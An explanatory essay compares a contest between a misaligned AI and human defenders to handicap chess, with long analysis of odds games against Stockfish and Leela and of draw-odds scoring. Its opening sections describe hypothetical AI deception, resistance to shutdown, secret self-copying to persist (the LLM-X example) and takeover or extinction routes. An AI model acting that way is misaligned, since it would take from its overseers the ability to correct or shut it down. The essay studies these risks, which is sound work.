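# Asymmetric victory conditions between a misaligned AI and human defenders

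## What does each side need in order to win?

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such goals can arise without anyone writing them in, because training on examples and feedback can instil behaviour that is close to what developers wanted but not quite the same. In a weak system the result is a nuisance. The worry is that a much more capable system could deceive the people who run it, resist being switched off and try to take control of things that people depend on, which would make it and people opponents.

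No such contest has taken place, so writers look for cases in which a stronger mind has competed with a weaker one under known rules. They most often use chess, especially handicap (or "odds") games, in which the stronger player starts with a disadvantage, such as fewer pieces or less time. At "queen odds", for example, the stronger player starts without a queen, the most powerful piece.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He saw little point in discussing the details, since nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent. The blogger titotal replied in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that an amateur can win with enough extra pieces, and had beaten the chess program Stockfish when it started without its queen. In this comparison, skill stands for intelligence, and pieces stand for resources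 such as weapons, people and electricity. A rogue AI that people discovered early might be far more intelligent than they are but still depend on them for power and servers.

The comparison is loose, and titotal lists several ways it overstates the human side's chances: the real world has secrets, new technology, betrayal and many more possible strategies than a chessboard. It also assumes that the AI has fewer resources. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and have more resources, in which case the AI would have no handicap.

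Chess players score one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. Elo ratings use these results to measure playing strength. A 400-point lead predicts about ten points scored for every one conceded, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the program a rating of 3700 against a human record of 2882, which implies a ratio of about 100 to 1. For titotal, rated around 1100, the formula gives one chance in 1.3 million against a slightly older Stockfish with all its pieces. The estimate means little at such a large rating gap, and titotal guesses that the most likely way to win would be to stumble on a bug.

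Elo predicts points rather than wins, so it rates a player who draws every game the same as one who wins half and loses half. This is harmless as long as both players value a draw equally.

### Four goals and one stalemate

A victory condition is the outcome a side must reach to count as having won. Both players in a chess odds game have the same one, checkmate, and removing one player's queen changes only their chances of reaching it. People and a misaligned AI may have different victory conditions, and each side can choose between a more demanding goal and a less demanding one.

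The most an AI could achieve is a complete win, after which humans can no longer contest the result. Human extinction would qualify, and so would a permanent loss of power that left people alive. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the position just short of this, in which an AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. The essay also distinguishes a single AI with that advantage from a group of AIs that could coordinate, and from many AIs that each seek power with no common plan, so treating "the AI" as one player with one strategy is a simplification.

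A less ambitious AI might aim only at persistence, which means continuing to run somewhere despite efforts to remove it. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical system, LLM-X, that would like to design a more powerful successor but cannot be sure the successor would keep its goals. Because this seems too risky, LLM-X secretly spreads copies of itself over the internet to secure its own existence before pursuing its other goals.

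The human defenders' modest goal is to hold out, avoiding defeat without defeating the AI. Their ambitious goal is shutdown, which means stopping every running copy of the system and keeping it stopped. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) write that if an all-out war with a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) ever came, humanity's goal would be to win it with as few casualties as possible. Their proposal includes an off-switch.

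The table shows which of these goals the two sides can reach together.

| | People hold out | People remove the AI for good |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI persists** | Compatible: a stalemate | Exclude each other |
| **The AI wins completely** | Exclude each other | Exclude each other |

Both sides get what they wanted in only one cell of the table. "Stalemate" here means any situation in which the AI still runs and people can still fight it. The table leaves out the possibility that everyone fails. An AI could kill the people who keep the power stations going and then stop for lack of electricity.

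Much of the argument about who would win is about which side a stalemate counts as a win for. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI has a 10% chance of a complete win, people have a 30% chance of removing it, and the other 60% is stalemate. The AI's chance of winning is 70% if it only needs to persist, and people's chance is 90% if they only need to hold out. These figures add up to 160% because both include the stalemate, and the AI's abilities and the human defences are the same in both cases. Someone who starts by assuming either that the AI only has to survive or that it has to conquer the world has therefore settled most of the question before looking at any evidence.

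Official definitions of "loss of control" over AI also disagree about whether control can be recovered, according to a comparison in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, reserves the term for cases with no clear path back to control. A long stalemate could therefore count as loss of control under the first definition but not the second. The paper proposes three grades: "deviation" for events that are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that people can still contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control for permanent outcomes as severe as extinction. Most stalemates would fall into the bounded grade.

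A stalemate with an AI can still end in defeat for either side, unlike a draw in chess. Its value to each side depends on the hazard, which is the probability that a side suffers final defeat in a given round if it has lasted until then. A round can be a year or one takeover attempt. If people face a hazard of one in ten each year and the AI faces one in a thousand, people will probably be defeated eventually, however calm the stalemate looks. If the numbers are swapped, the AI will probably be shut down eventually. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a scenario in which people misjudge this. They switch off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one, then behave as though they had unlimited time to build better systems.

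### "Lucky once"

One of the two rival claims is that the defender must succeed every time and the attacker only once. The best-known version comes from the Provisional IRA, the paramilitary group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October 1984 it bombed the Brighton hotel where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and most of her cabinet were staying. *IRA bomb kills 3 at Brighton* (Riddell, Brown and Wood, 1984) reported that at least three people had died and 30 were injured, and that the IRA had given a statement to the Press Association in Dublin. Thatcher was unhurt, and the IRA told her that "we only have to be lucky once", while she would "have to be lucky always". This wording appears in *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton* by the republican journalist Mac Eoin, on the news site TheJournal.ie, and in the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last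 document*.

The IRA's claim that it only had to be lucky once is true of a single assassination but doubtful as a description of the war. Killing a prime minister would not by itself have ended British rule. By Riddell and colleagues' count, the IRA and a smaller republican group had already killed 85 people in attacks on the British mainland since 1972, and the British government had not given way. Thatcher reacted to the Brighton bombing by saying that talks on Ireland must now go very slowly or stop, so as not to seem a concession to bombs, according to state papers quoted by TheJournal.ie. The claim may fit an AI better than it fitted the IRA, because a complete win by an AI would leave nobody to carry on as before.

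The other slogan comes from Henry Kissinger's *The Vietnam Negotiations* (1969), which counts among the cardinal maxims of guerrilla war that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose", while a conventional army loses if it does not win. This goes further than the IRA's line, since Kissinger's guerrilla does not need even one decisive success.

Kissinger had reasons for thinking the maxim held in Vietnam. The South Vietnamese government had to show that it could protect people nearly everywhere, probably to a level well over 90%. The guerrillas only had to keep it from consolidating its authority and preserve enough forces to dominate the population once the United States tired of the war. An occasional raid or assassination could shake a village's confidence for months. Much of the argument depends on the United States tiring first. Its troops could go home, and its public would accept far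 fewer losses than Hanoi would. An AI that merely persists wins in Kissinger's sense if people eventually give up trying to remove it, or if delay helps it in some other way.

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) argued that ordinary computer security tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to stop every attempt to get past the safety mechanisms, because one failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery. They considered that standard unachievable. Their "Fundamental Theorem of Security" holds that every security system eventually fails, and that anyone whose system has not failed yet should "just wait longer". They support this with a long list of picked locks, prison escapes, forged signatures and broken cryptographic protocols rather than a proof. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse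 of Oneshotness upon ASI* adds the example of space probes, which stay out of reach when something goes wrong.

In its strongest form, the claim is that people face an indefinite series of attempts, no defence is perfect, and the first successful attempt is final. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* accepts that a failure we never want has to be avoided on every try, but points out that people can still learn from failures that are not final.

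### Stopping it once

The opposing claim is that the AI has the harder task. An AI that means to take over has to carry out a long plan, mostly in secret, on machines that other people own. It has to get through testing without revealing its intentions, acquire resources and then act, and a single discovery along the way may be enough for people to shut it down. According to titotal, it would also be hard for the AI to outthink a physical attack, such as a missile on its way to the server farm.

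Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gives the most demanding list of what the AI would need, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, asked how an AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change. They concluded that it would need four things:

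- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people, since finishing the job would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

The attempt fails if any one of the four is missing, or if it leaves enough survivors for humanity to eventually recover. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and the team thought a few thousand could be enough. Vermeer does not rule out extinction, and accepts that someone might build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

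Vermeer's team set a very demanding victory condition for the AI. It must cause human extinction, and global catastrophe or the collapse of society is not enough. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI in control would not need to hurry, since it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. For the Observatory, the AI has won once people permanently lose control, because it could cause extinction later. For Vermeer's team, humans have not lost while some communities survive. The two sides could therefore agree about pathogens and missiles and still disagree about who is likely to win.

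The two claims do not strictly contradict each other. The AI needs every step to work in just one attempt, so people need at least one step to fail in every attempt. People's chances improve when the AI's plan has more steps and worsen when the AI gets more attempts. The claims differ over the word "once". Catching the AI once is enough if it leads to shutdown. If it only ends that attempt and copies of the system are still running, people have to catch the next attempt as well.

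## What do handicap games against computers show, and what goals do they assume?

titotal played the games that started this debate on Lichess, a free chess website, against Stockfish 14 at the site's strongest level. Lichess ratings run higher than those of FIDE, the international chess federation: titotal's 1600 for rapid games there corresponds to about 1100 on the FIDE scale.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games | titotal's win rate |
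|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | about 90% |
| Two bishops | 4 | about 50% |
| Rook | about 50 | about 2% |
| Knight | a few | 0% |

These are small samples, and two wins in four games would be unsurprising if the true win rate were anywhere between 10% and 90%. The method behind the wins is more informative. Players count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one, so at queen odds titotal started with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. titotal avoided obvious blunders and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. With all the bishops and knights gone, the count would be 27 to 18, a 50% lead, and Stockfish would have few pieces left for setting traps.

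The rook was much less useful than the two bishops, although it is nominally worth only one point less. A rook starts in the corner and usually comes into play late, so titotal in effect played the opening with equal forces and had lost most of the lead by the time the extra rook could do anything. People's advantage over an AI in armies or factories would likewise count for less if they needed months to use it.

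Robert Miles claims that nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal takes this to assume that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find a plan to overcome any shortage of resources. By the same reasoning, titotal replied, Stockfish should obviously beat an amateur at queen odds, but it did not. titotal inferred that a large enough lead in resources can overcome any lead in intelligence, so a less intelligent AI under human control might help people beat a smarter rogue one.

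This shows that such a lead exists, but not how large it is. A reader who reviewed titotal's post on the forum LessWrong found the conclusion obvious, since anyone can beat a smarter opponent if they have enough extra options. titotal agreed that 30% more people would be far from enough, because generals have often won while badly outnumbered. The weaker side also needs some skill to use its advantage. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth around 1000 Elo to a player of International Master strength (the title below grandmaster), about 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

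### Training a program to play from behind

The main objection to the experiment is that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It chooses the move that gives the best result if the other player replies as well as possible. This rule works well in an even game, but when the program is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so the rule does little to favor a move that loses only if the other player finds several difficult replies.

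A contributor to the forum discussion *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* describes a lost position in which Black can either allow a capture that White is sure to make, after which most players would resign, or allow a checkmate that White might miss. A practical player risks the checkmate, because a 1% chance of escaping is better than a 0.001% chance. Lichess explains the same idea with rock-paper-scissors. Choosing at random is safe against everyone but doesn't exploit an opponent who always throws rock. Throwing paper exploits that opponent, but they may notice and switch to scissors.

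Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program whose neural network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. The network normally learns by playing against itself, so it trains against an opponent of equal strength. For their first attempt at handicap games, the developers kept this network and added "contempt", a setting that adjusts the program's play for a weaker opponent. By early 2024, this version played at a Lichess rapid rating of about 1800 without its queen, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. By the Elo formula, titotal, rated 1600, would score about 24% of the points against it, compared with a 90% win rate against Stockfish at the same handicap.

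Contempt worked badly when more pieces were missing. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the network played as though absent bishops were still on the board and neglected the weaknesses they left behind. The developers therefore began to train networks specifically for odds games, in three steps:

1. They obtained a stand-in for human opponents. One was Maia, a network that learned from human games on Lichess to predict what a person would play, whether or not it was the best move. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, report that it predicts the exact move up to 53% of the time, while versions of Leela match it about 43% of the time and Stockfish about 38%.
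2. They had the stand-in play a Leela network that started without a piece. The two never swapped colours. In the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, begun by Kaufman, the developer Kolby Mcgowan says that the team used to generate 100,000 such games for a network and now generates upwards of 400,000.
3. They retrained the Leela network on these games. For the colour with the missing piece, it learned which moves tend to win against human-like play. For the other colour, it learned how people tend to reply.

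The result is a network that misjudges chess positions in ways that help it against people. The queen-odds network rates its starting position, a queen down, as completely equal. In *LeelaQueenOdds*, its developer, notune, warns people of this in case they want to analyse normal games with it.

The developers also had to change how Leela looks ahead. Its search builds a tree of possible continuations, one visit at a time. At each branch it follows the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average result the search has found so far after that move, and U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom visited. Normally the search applies this rule to both players, so the simulated opponent plays better as the search continues. Eventually the search finds the reply that defeats each trap, and Leela abandons the trap.

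In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) proposed keeping the imagined opponent weak. After the search has made N visits to a position where the opponent is to move, it fixes the probability of picking each reply at n/N, where n is the number of those visits that went to that reply. Suppose N is 40, the setting that notune recommends when Leela has White at queen odds, and that 30 of the 40 visits went to a natural-looking reply and 10 to the only good defence. The search will keep picking the natural reply three times out of four, even after thousands more visits have shown that it loses. Meanwhile, the program's choice of its own moves keeps improving.

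Joshi compared the two kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more computing power eventually made the program worse at odds play. This may be why titotal still won easily at queen odds after giving Stockfish more time to think. The new search added about 150 Elo in games against people online.

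A program that relies on a model of its opponent can also be wrong about the opponent. In July 2025 the developers tried a new network in the queen-odds bot because it had done well against other programs. Weak players who had never beaten the bot began to win. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, who had played 9,089 games against the bot, announced his second victory, but *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* (Kaufman, 2025) explains that he had beaten the new network. Kaufman did not know why this network failed against people. Another player had noticed that it readily exchanged pieces, which the usual bot tries hard to avoid and which was how titotal had beaten Stockfish.

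### Results by rating and handicap

LeelaPieceOdds plays with larger and more varied handicaps, from two missing knights to a missing queen and both rooks. Gillen (2025), in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, downloaded its games from Lichess and plotted how often people won, by handicap, rating and time limit. Leela always moves quickly, so the time limit effectively limits only the human. Gillen suggests that people who want to be impressed choose a handicap at which players of their rating win less than a third of their games.

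Gillen, who won somewhat more often than the figures predict, thinks they overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or move on to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Players may also copy Leela's quick pace and play worse than usual. A commenter pointed out that people resign early because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch. Many of the groups are small, and one player with more than a thousand games accounts for a spike among those rated 1400 to 1499. When Gillen estimated the rating at which people would break even at each handicap, Gillen guessed that these effects had inflated the results by a couple of hundred points.

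Prize events avoid some of these problems, because players have a reason to try hard, and organisers can watch for cheating. The estimates below use the FIDE rating scale and come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). "Classical" means 90 minutes for the game plus 30 seconds per move, and blitz games last a few minutes.

| Leela starts without | Pace | Human rating needed to break even |
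|---|---|---|
| Knight | Classical | about 2600, a strong grandmaster |
| Rook | Classical | about 2400, an International Master |
| Two knights | Classical | about 2000 |
| Queen | Blitz | close to an International Master |

In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, against opponents who included International Masters and a grandmaster. The organisers then allowed players an extra second per move. Several more grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won 20 to 14.

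Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected that such fast games prove little because it is too easy to overlook something simple. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), he asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman answered that strong players rarely agree to long games for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect in them, but accepted that the bots would perform several hundred Elo worse at that pace. Leela Chess Zero's estimate of the difference between blitz and classical at rook odds is about 600 Elo. The same handicap can therefore be hopeless or comfortable for the same player, depending on the time limit. A contest with an AI has no agreed time limit, and it would matter a great deal whether people had minutes or months to respond.

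titotal's numbers were thus largely a fact about Stockfish. The general inference survives, since even Leela loses to weak players when the handicap is large enough. One of Gillen's commenters, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, beat it after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. What has changed is the confidence anyone can have about where that point lies. At knight odds, the best earlier result against grandmasters at a comparable pace was 7 points out of 21, by the program Komodo Dragon. A retrained Leela scored 15 out of 18 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, according to Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*. Both programs were already far stronger than any human, so the large gain came from practice at this particular task. An estimate of how many resources would be enough against an AI could be just as badly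 out if it rested on an AI that had never trained for the contest.

Gillen thinks the games are most useful for people who assume that resources always beat intelligence. The games do less to settle the argument about AI control, the proposal to confine possibly misaligned AIs and make them do safety research. Gillen agrees with supporters of AI control that people could plausibly contain AIs of near-human ability, but doubts the plan because people would struggle to tell good research from research that only looks good, and because developers would keep making an AI smarter when it failed to solve the problem.

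### What the games assume about goals

All these results come from games with the same rules about winning. Both players want checkmate, a draw is worth half a point to each, the game ends, the loser can play again, and winning harms neither player. Each of these conditions could be absent from a contest between people and an AI, and the absence of most of them could favour either side.

Both players in chess have the same goal, checkmate, and being ahead is worth nothing until a player achieves it. Many of Leela's opponents had trouble with this step. According to Leela Chess Zero, beating it in the queen-for-knight games took more than 70 moves on average, and players often failed to win endgames in which they were only about a piece ahead. If people only have to hold out against an AI, they don't need to turn a lead into a win, so the odds games understate their chances. The games overstate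 their chances if the AI only has to persist while people have to find and remove every copy. Chess scoring is also zero-sum, whereas a stalemate between people and an AI could give each side what it needed.

The value of a draw is a convention, and the people who run these games already adjust it. notune's recommended settings value a draw at −0.4 when Leela has White and 0.6 when it has Black, instead of the neutral 0. In the 2026 challenge, the prize required more wins than losses. Participants found it fairly easy to draw by repeating moves while far ahead, but draws did little to help them win the prize. They would have done much better under a rule that paid them for not losing, just as a stalemate outside chess helps whichever side can tolerate it.

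Chess games also have to end, if only by the clock, and lost pieces can be replaced only by promoting a pawn. A standoff between an AI and people could last for years while both sides grew. An AI that started the equivalent of a queen down might use that time to earn money, copy itself and make up the difference. People might use it to trace the AI's copies and secure the machines it depends on, so the lack of a fixed end could favour either side. In odds chess, more thinking time helps the weaker player much more than the stronger one, but the stronger player cannot use that time to gain resources outside the game.

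Being able to play again greatly affects the results. Xiong lost on the first day of trying, and said that earlier practice against the queen-odds bots had helped. One of Gillen's commenters, with a blitz rating around 2470, needed about 70 games at queen odds to get above 50%. People who could not survive a first defeat would have none of this practice, and the AI might lack it too. Gillen quotes *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, which argues that an AI caught in a failed attempt would probably be much worse off, and might be unable to learn from the failure because of limits on its memory. Leela, by contrast, had hundreds of thousands of training games in which losing did it no harm.

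The meaning of titotal's scores also depends on whether a defeat is final. Nine wins out of ten is a crushing result in a match, but if a single loss had ended everything, titotal would have lost within those ten games. A player with a 90% chance of winning each game would win all ten only 35% of the time. The rook-odds games look hopeless as a match, but a player who needed only one win and could keep trying got it after about 50 attempts. The AI therefore benefits if only people's defeats are final, while people benefit if the AI's first failure leads to shutdown.

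The last assumption is that the winner's losses don't matter. A checkmate counts the same whether the winner has lost one pawn or nearly everything, and titotal's method depended on this because it meant giving up piece after piece in equal exchanges. Governments could not treat cities or armies that way, and they might hesitate even to switch off computers that their economies relied on. An AI that did not care about such losses would benefit from this reluctance. But the AI may depend on people for power and hardware, and as long as it does, some of its most destructive options would defeat it too.

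## How much does it help to need only a draw?

Chess organisers sometimes give one player an easier goal through draw odds, which count a draw as a win for that player. The rule is most familiar from Armageddon games, which are used to break a tie that earlier games have left unresolved. White gets more thinking time but has to win, while Black gets less time and needs only a draw. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) describes Armageddon as the most common final tiebreaker in elite tournaments and gives the example of five minutes for White and four for Black.

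Needing only a draw is a large advantage between players of similar strength. Kaufman (2019), in *armageddon in norway chess*, gives rough figures for closely matched masters: White wins 30% of games, Black wins 20%, and the rest are draws. If draws count as wins for Black, Black's share rises from 20% to 70%. A fair Armageddon game gives White enough extra time to offset this, so the amount of extra time is a measure of the advantage.

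### What players pay for draw odds

Norway Chess, an annual elite tournament, follows every drawn classical game with an Armageddon game, in which White gets ten minutes and Black gets seven, but Black wins if the game is drawn. Norway Chess' *Breaking Ties* (2025) counts 194 of these games since 2019, with 101 wins for White and 93 for Black. Overall, then, White's three extra minutes came close to cancelling Black's draw odds. Results varied a lot over shorter runs. Black won only two of the first 16 games in 2022 (Kaufman, *Norway Armageddon*, 2022), and White won about 64% in 2025. The organisers kept the same time limits in 2026 (Crowther, *14th Norway Chess 2026 (Games and Results)*, 2026).

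Other organisers let the players set Black's time by bidding. Each player secretly writes down the least time they would accept to play Black. The lower bidder plays Black with that much time, and White gets a fixed amount. McShane (2023), in *Bidding one's time*, describes two such games, a playoff for the 2010 US Championship and a 2023 game between Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. ChessBase's *US Ch* gives the bids from the 2013 US Championship, and *Nakamura Earns Rematch Vs. Carlsen In Grand Final* (2025) gives those for a game between Nakamura and Ian Nepomniachtchi.

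| Game | White's time | Black's time | Black's time as a share of White's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Armageddon | 5:00 | 4:00 | 80% |
| Norway Chess | 10:00 | 7:00 | 70% |
| Nepomniachtchi v Nakamura, 2025 | 10:00 | 6:37 | 66% |
| Nakamura v Carlsen, 2023 | 15:00 | 8:58 | 60% |
| Kamsky v Ramirez, 2013 | 45:00 | 19:45 | 44% |
| Shulman v Kamsky, 2010 | 60:00 | 25:00 | 42% |

Black accepted a smaller share of White's time in longer games. One likely reason is that players with more time make fewer mistakes, so more games end in draws. Similarly, McShane argues that stronger players draw more often, so White needs a larger time advantage to make the game fair. Extra minutes also help less when both players already have plenty, so White would need a larger time advantage in longer games even if draw odds were worth the same in every game.

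The bids are only a rough measure of what draw odds are worth, because each player is also guessing what the other will bid. In 2023 Nakamura bid 8:59 and lost Black to Carlsen, whose bid was one second lower. A contributor to the forum question *is armageddon more fair in a vickrey auction* (2023) pointed out that Carlsen might have accepted seven minutes, in which case we can learn little from his bid about the shortest time he would have taken. In 2010 Gata Kamsky took Black with 25 minutes, drew, and became US champion. He said afterwards that he should have bid around 30 minutes, according to FIDE's *Gata Kamsky Wins U.S. Chess Championship* (2010). A reader commenting on Chess Daily News' *Kamsky chooses Black and draw odd* (2010) noted that Yury Shulman had bid 39:55, so Kamsky could have had almost 15 minutes more. Some players would rather need a win and have more time. Nepomniachtchi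 bid the full ten minutes in 2025, which guaranteed him White.

Chess programs draw so often against each other that draw odds can matter more than which program is better. In Kaufman's 2019 thread, Kai Laskos reported a match of 100 very fast games in which a stronger version of the program Komodo won 18, lost 6 and drew 76 against a weaker version. With draw odds, the weaker version would have won 82–18. Laskos also had the two play with draw odds for one side and twice as much time for the other. The stronger version scored 75 out of 100 with one of these advantages and 50 with the other, so doubling the time roughly cancelled the draw odds. In longer games, cancelling them would take a larger time advantage, and Kaufman guessed in 2022 that even five times as much time might not be enough for the best programs.

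### Rybka against Joel Benjamin

Draw odds help much less when one player is so much stronger that draws are rare. In January 2008 the program Rybka played eight games against the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin, with all the pieces on the board. Benjamin had White, 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and draw odds. The score was 2–2 after four games, but Rybka won the next four. It finished with six wins and two draws, so it won the match 6–2 with draws counted as wins for Benjamin, or 7–1 by normal scoring. *Rybka vs GM Joel Benjamin 2008 Draw Odds Match*, a forum thread begun by modolief (2022), collects the results and most of the games.

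The draw in the fourth game took 139 moves. Benjamin kept the position blocked and for long stretches moved the king back and forth between two squares, while Rybka rearranged its pieces without finding a way through. Benjamin was making no progress toward a win, but under these rules the draw earned a full point.

Rybka had earlier played matches in which it started each game without one pawn, a different pawn each time. In 2007 it beat the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest 5.5–2.5 and then Benjamin 4.5–3.5, according to *The Dzindzi – Rybka 3 Handicap Match* (Kaufman, 2008). Kaufman, who worked on Rybka, adds that the second score would have been 5–3 if it had included the replay of a game the team had to forfeit because of a wrong setting.

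Benjamin scored 3.5 out of 8 with an extra pawn but only 2 out of 8 with draw odds, even though the draw-odds match was slower, which usually helps the human, and gave him White in every game instead of half of them. An extra pawn seems to have helped him more than draw odds did, perhaps because a pawn helps from the first move, while draw odds help only if the player survives to the end. Two eight-game matches are weak evidence for this, and Rybka may have improved between them.

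A third opponent, Roman Dzindzichashvili, who had once been among the world's top ten, tied Rybka 4–4 at pawn odds in early 2008, with two wins for each side and four draws (Polgar, 2008). That July they played four games in which Rybka gave up the pawn in front of its king's bishop, a larger handicap because it exposes the king. Rybka won 2.5–1.5, with one win and three draws. If draws had counted as human wins, Dzindzichashvili would have won 3–1.

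### Rescoring the Jerusalem match

This recount can be applied to past odds matches. The classical match held in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 is a good example, because the organisers supervised the players and paid prizes for both wins and draws. Nineteen people met at a chess club, and most of them played two games against Leela, which moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once. Leela started without a rook in 31 of the 38 games. It won 18 of these, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero.

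The two sides' chances depend on what each needs:

| Goal | Leela | People |
|---|---|---|
| Win outright | 18 of 31 (58%) | 5 of 31 (16%) |
| Avoid defeat | 26 of 31 (84%) | 13 of 31 (42%) |

To express the difference in Elo, treat every game as either a success or a failure for the human player. Divide the successes by the failures, take the base-10 logarithm and multiply by 400:

- If people must win, they have 5 successes and 26 failures: 400 × log(5/26) = −286.
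- If people need only hold out, they have 13 successes and 18 failures: 400 × log(13/18) = −57.

Counting draws as wins is therefore worth about 230 Elo to people. Taking away Leela's rook instead of its knight helps them by a similar amount, about 200 Elo by Leela Chess Zero's estimates. Playing at a classical pace instead of blitz helps them far more, by about 600 Elo.

Under normal scoring, people got 9 points to Leela's 22 over 31 games, which puts them 155 Elo behind. Their average rating was 2166, so Leela performed at 2321, the figure that Leela Chess Zero published. The same games would give Leela a rating of about 2450 if people had to win, and about 2220 if they only had to draw.

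The calculation reduces to one formula. If people win W games, draw D and lose L, moving their goal from winning to holding out is worth

400 × log[(W + D)(D + L) / (W × L)].

Swapping W and L leaves the result unchanged, so draw odds would also be worth 230 Elo to Leela. The value of draw odds is zero when there are no draws and grows as draws become more common. It also grows when one side hardly ever wins, which can make it misleading. For example, Benjamin won no games against Rybka, so the formula gives an infinite value, even though he drew only a quarter of the games.

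The next table applies the same method to other matches. The Leela blitz results, again from Leela Chess Zero, cover its games at rook odds since February 2025 against grandmasters in the world's top 50. They may include the games from Nakamura's match, also blitz at rook odds, which is listed separately and comes from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

| Match | Program's wins, draws, losses | Normal score, program first | Score with draws as human wins | Value of the easier goal |
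|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dzindzichashvili, pawn odds | 2, 4, 2 | 4–4 | 2–6 | 380 Elo |
| Nakamura, rook odds, blitz | 7, 5, 2 | 9.5–4.5 | 7–7 | 310 Elo |
| Jerusalem, rook odds, classical | 18, 8, 5 | 22–9 | 18–13 | 230 Elo |
| Top-50 grandmasters, rook odds, blitz | 39, 11, 9 | 44.5–14.5 | 39–20 | 180 Elo |

Leela won 66% of its games against the top-50 grandmasters, drew 19% and lost 15%, so the grandmasters avoided defeat in 34%. Needing only a draw would have turned Nakamura's clear defeat into a tie, but the grandmasters as a group and the players in Jerusalem would still have lost.

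With only 31 games, the true value of draw odds in Jerusalem could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 380 Elo. For the 59 blitz games, the range is about 80 to 280. These ranges overlap too much to conclude from the estimates of 230 and 180 that draw odds are worth more in slow games. The Jerusalem games may also understate how well people did, because anyone who beat Leela at rook odds in the first round moved to knight odds for the second. Most of the rook-odds players were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often better than their ratings suggest.

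### Why players would not have played the same games

The bigger problem is that rescoring finished games assumes the players would have made the same moves under the new rules, and they probably wouldn't have.

Draws against the chess engine Leela show most clearly how much it helps to need only a draw. Leela plays as if its opponent is strong enough to score 50% at the given handicap. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that, as a result, Leela often allows an early draw by repetition if the human gets through the opening well. A player can claim this kind of draw when the same position occurs three times. Weaker players accept it, while stronger ones play on.

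If the human had draw odds, both decisions would be mistakes. A repetition would be as bad for Leela as checkmate, so it should avoid one even if that meant accepting a worse position. The strong player who turned down a safe draw to try for a win, and then lost, should have taken the draw. Leela avoiding repetitions would lower the human score, while humans taking safe draws would raise it. Jerusalem's prizes for draws probably made the players there somewhat more willing to accept one, but Leela was still playing as though a draw was worth half a point.

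The 2026 queen-for-knight challenge had the opposite incentive, because its prize required more wins than losses over 30 games, and hardly anyone came close. In the thread where Whittington objected to such fast games, Kaufman wrote that Kacper Drozdowski, an International Master and one of the best online blitz players, scored 8 points from 30 at the original time limit. Titled players played more than 400 games at the slower pace the organisers later allowed. Felix Xie scored 25–32, the best result apart from Xiong's win, and the Leela Chess Zero project says that almost nobody else came near 30%.

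Draws were easier to get, since Leela usually allowed a repetition while it was still far behind, but thirty draws would have left a player level and without the prize. People therefore kept trying to win positions they could have drawn, and often lost. This makes a low score in this challenge poor evidence about how many of these players could have held out. The next challenge, in which Leela started without either knight, gave draws even less value. To claim the prize, a player had to be ahead overall and have at least ten wins, so one lucky win followed by a long run of draws was not enough.

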